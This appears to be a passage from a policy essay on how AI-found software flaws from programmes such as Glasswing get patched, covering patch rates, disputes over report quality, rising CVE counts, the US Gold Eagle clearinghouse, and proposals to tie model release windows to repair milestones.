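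The figures allow a rough estimate of how fast open-source maintainers patch flaws. By early September, the ledger listed about 2,300 flaws as reported or fixed. Even if all 629 patches in November fixed those flaws, maintainers had patched only 27% of them after at least eight weeks. In Commey's terms, that is a rate of at most about 2.1 per year, somewhat lower than the 2.5 in the examples with quick repairs.

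At that rate, a flaw reported on the day Glasswing began would have had about a 56% chance of being patched by late August, when the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. The patch rate for genuine flaws could be higher, since some reports were mistaken and Anthropic may have missed patches that maintainers released quietly. But maintainers learned of most flaws much later than April, and the estimate omits the time needed to review a flaw before reporting it and to install a patch after its release. Many open-source users therefore probably had no protection from a given flaw when attackers first got a comparable open-weight model.

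VulnCheck's criticism is stronger on the quality of the reports. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic's "true positive" rate of 94.2% covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed. It also includes real bugs that someone had already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, and reports of these can still waste a volunteer's time.

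In May, Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data transfer tool curl, said that hours of checking had shown only one of five "confirmed" findings from Mythos Preview to be a vulnerability, and that it was of low severity. VulnCheck says that of 34 published reports from Anthropic's later open-source scanner, curl rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine. Since late October, curl has required low- and medium-severity reports to be filed as public issues because of what the project called an "avalanche" of reports.

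Garrity also warned that unreported findings become outdated because other people find the same flaws first. The ledger listed two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. Better record-keeping may explain some of the increase. But if many of the duplicates were found independently, attackers could be finding the same flaws too, which is a good reason to report serious flaws before searching for thousands more.

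VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, as Cornelißen notes, so it has an interest in a dramatic story. Cornelißen also runs a competing project, KIberschutz, which uses AI to look for flaws in open-source software. It checks every finding and attaches evidence before reporting it, and by its own count 80% of its 120 findings now have fixes. A few careful reports to 15 projects are much easier to handle than thousands to 680, but the contrast suggests that better reports lead to more fixes.

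### More recorded flaws, but a steady share exploited

VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVEs (entries in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities) between January and 9 November 2026. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the figure for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

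The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to the same report. In an August interview with Bressers (2026), Garrity said that the number of exploited flaws had not grown from the year before, and took this as a sign of hype. That conclusion may have been premature. If the share stayed the same while the total doubled, attackers exploited about twice as many flaws, and defenders have to deal with all of them even though the percentage is unchanged.

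Attackers have exploited two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. One was a critical flaw in Ghost, a publishing platform, that let anyone read a site's database without signing in. VulnCheck thinks this low figure undermines the warnings that came with Mythos Preview. But a successful head start for defenders would also keep the figure low, because its purpose is to get flaws fixed before attackers can use them. The count also leaves out the thousands of findings that Anthropic has not yet made public, because it includes only flaws with CVEs.

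### Speeding up repairs

The developers now focus more on fixing flaws. In June, OpenAI said that deploying patches had become a more pressing problem than finding flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Refocuses Cybersecurity Efforts on Patching Over Discovery*. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches and check new code before releasing it.

These tools work best for people who control the system they want to fix. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman describes asking a public OpenAI model to check his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them within about an hour. Businesses using Anthropic's code scanner patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Opus 4.7, which was already public. Anthropic says these businesses patched faster than open-source projects largely because they were fixing their own code and did not have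 to wait for volunteers.

Brockman, OpenAI's president, says the company doesn't want its tools just to produce more findings for people to check. He advises organisations to have an AI agent check their own systems immediately, identify which of their known flaws attackers could exploit, and then write and test a patch for each confirmed problem. He would keep human review for important changes. This is sensible advice for companies with engineers. A small organisation that only uses other people's software mostly needs help installing updates.

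OpenAI's October blueprint for supporting defenders, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, describes the present as a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced hacking tools become widely available. It calls for giving defenders access to leading models, along with stronger safeguards, modernised cybersecurity and more resilient public institutions. OpenAI sells cybersecurity tools and would profit if governments bought them, but better-equipped public bodies would also help with the slow steps that no model can perform alone.

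On the same day, OpenAI published *Patch the Planet*, which describes an urgent two-month effort to fix two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The security company Calif had found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, and another company, Wiz, independently discovered and reported both. PHP's maintainers led the fixes, while Cloudflare and others prepared protections before the flaws became public.

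Such an effort works for a few critical flaws, but nobody could assemble a coalition for each of 5,000. *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, argues that shared software needs sustained investment beyond fixes. Paying maintainers for their time would be a good start, since everyone else is waiting for them.

Companies can also share the work of repair. Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, has made its private clearinghouse, Lightwell, available to all its customers. Lightwell had remediated 400 open-source vulnerabilities by October, according to *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026). That is a substantial number compared with the 629 patches on Anthropic's dashboard, though the two programmes may count repairs differently.

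### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The US government set up its own clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in July. The June executive order on AI had directed three departments to create one with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. According to the law firm McDonald Hopkins, the order directs the clearinghouse to coordinate scanning for vulnerabilities, confirm them, and prioritize repairs and patch distribution. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of War developed Gold Eagle with companies.

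The Record describes two main parts of Gold Eagle. An intake platform, built with help from Carnegie Mellon University, receives reports. A second system lets participants share reports securely, confirm and rank them, and coordinate disclosure and repairs. If several AI companies scan the same program, Gold Eagle could combine their findings into one report for the maintainer instead of several overlapping ones. The growing number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger suggests that this would save a lot of time.

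A clearinghouse can do this only if companies give it their findings. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* says the clearinghouse's success depends on whether industry trusts it enough. Companies have reason to hesitate, because a central list of unpatched flaws would be extremely valuable to a thief. They may also worry that the NSA, which is part of the Department of War, would use the flaws for attacks. Clear rules against this would make it easier for companies, especially those with foreign customers, to take part.

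The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) said the clearinghouse had already begun receiving and ranking flaws, but gave no figures for how many had been fixed or how long repairs took. The government should publish both, along with the time between each patch's release and its installation on important systems. Those figures would fill the largest gap in the evidence from Glasswing.

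### Windows that end on milestones

Developers usually set a head start as a fixed period, which is a poor guide to whether defenders are ready. If maintainers have hardly begun repairs when a 90-day head start ends, most of their users are still exposed. Commey recommends tying public release to results instead. These could include tested patches, protection for particular systems, coverage of the open-source code those systems depend on, and support for organisations that can't deploy the fixes themselves.

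For example, a developer could name the 200 most widely used open-source programs and promise to wait until maintainers have patched every confirmed critical flaw in 95% of them. It could also require that most known users have installed the patches. The number of flaws found would be a bad milestone, because a developer could reach it by running its model for longer while the backlog of repairs grew.

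Milestones can be abused too. Partners may have little reason to finish while they benefit from exclusive access, and a developer that earns money from restricted access might not mind the delay. One neglected program could also delay everyone else's access indefinitely. A final date would limit these problems, much as deadlines in coordinated disclosure discourage software makers from delaying fixes. Someone other than the developer should check whether the milestones have been met.

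The developer should also be ready to reconsider a restriction early. Commey suggests a review when a foreign competitor publishes new weights, when a model becomes much cheaper to run, when people are seen removing its safeguards, or when defenders fail to deploy the protections they promised. If an equally capable open-weight model appears halfway through a window, sophisticated attackers no longer have to wait. The developer could then admit many more defenders at once, while keeping its filters on the public version as long as they still hinder opportunists.
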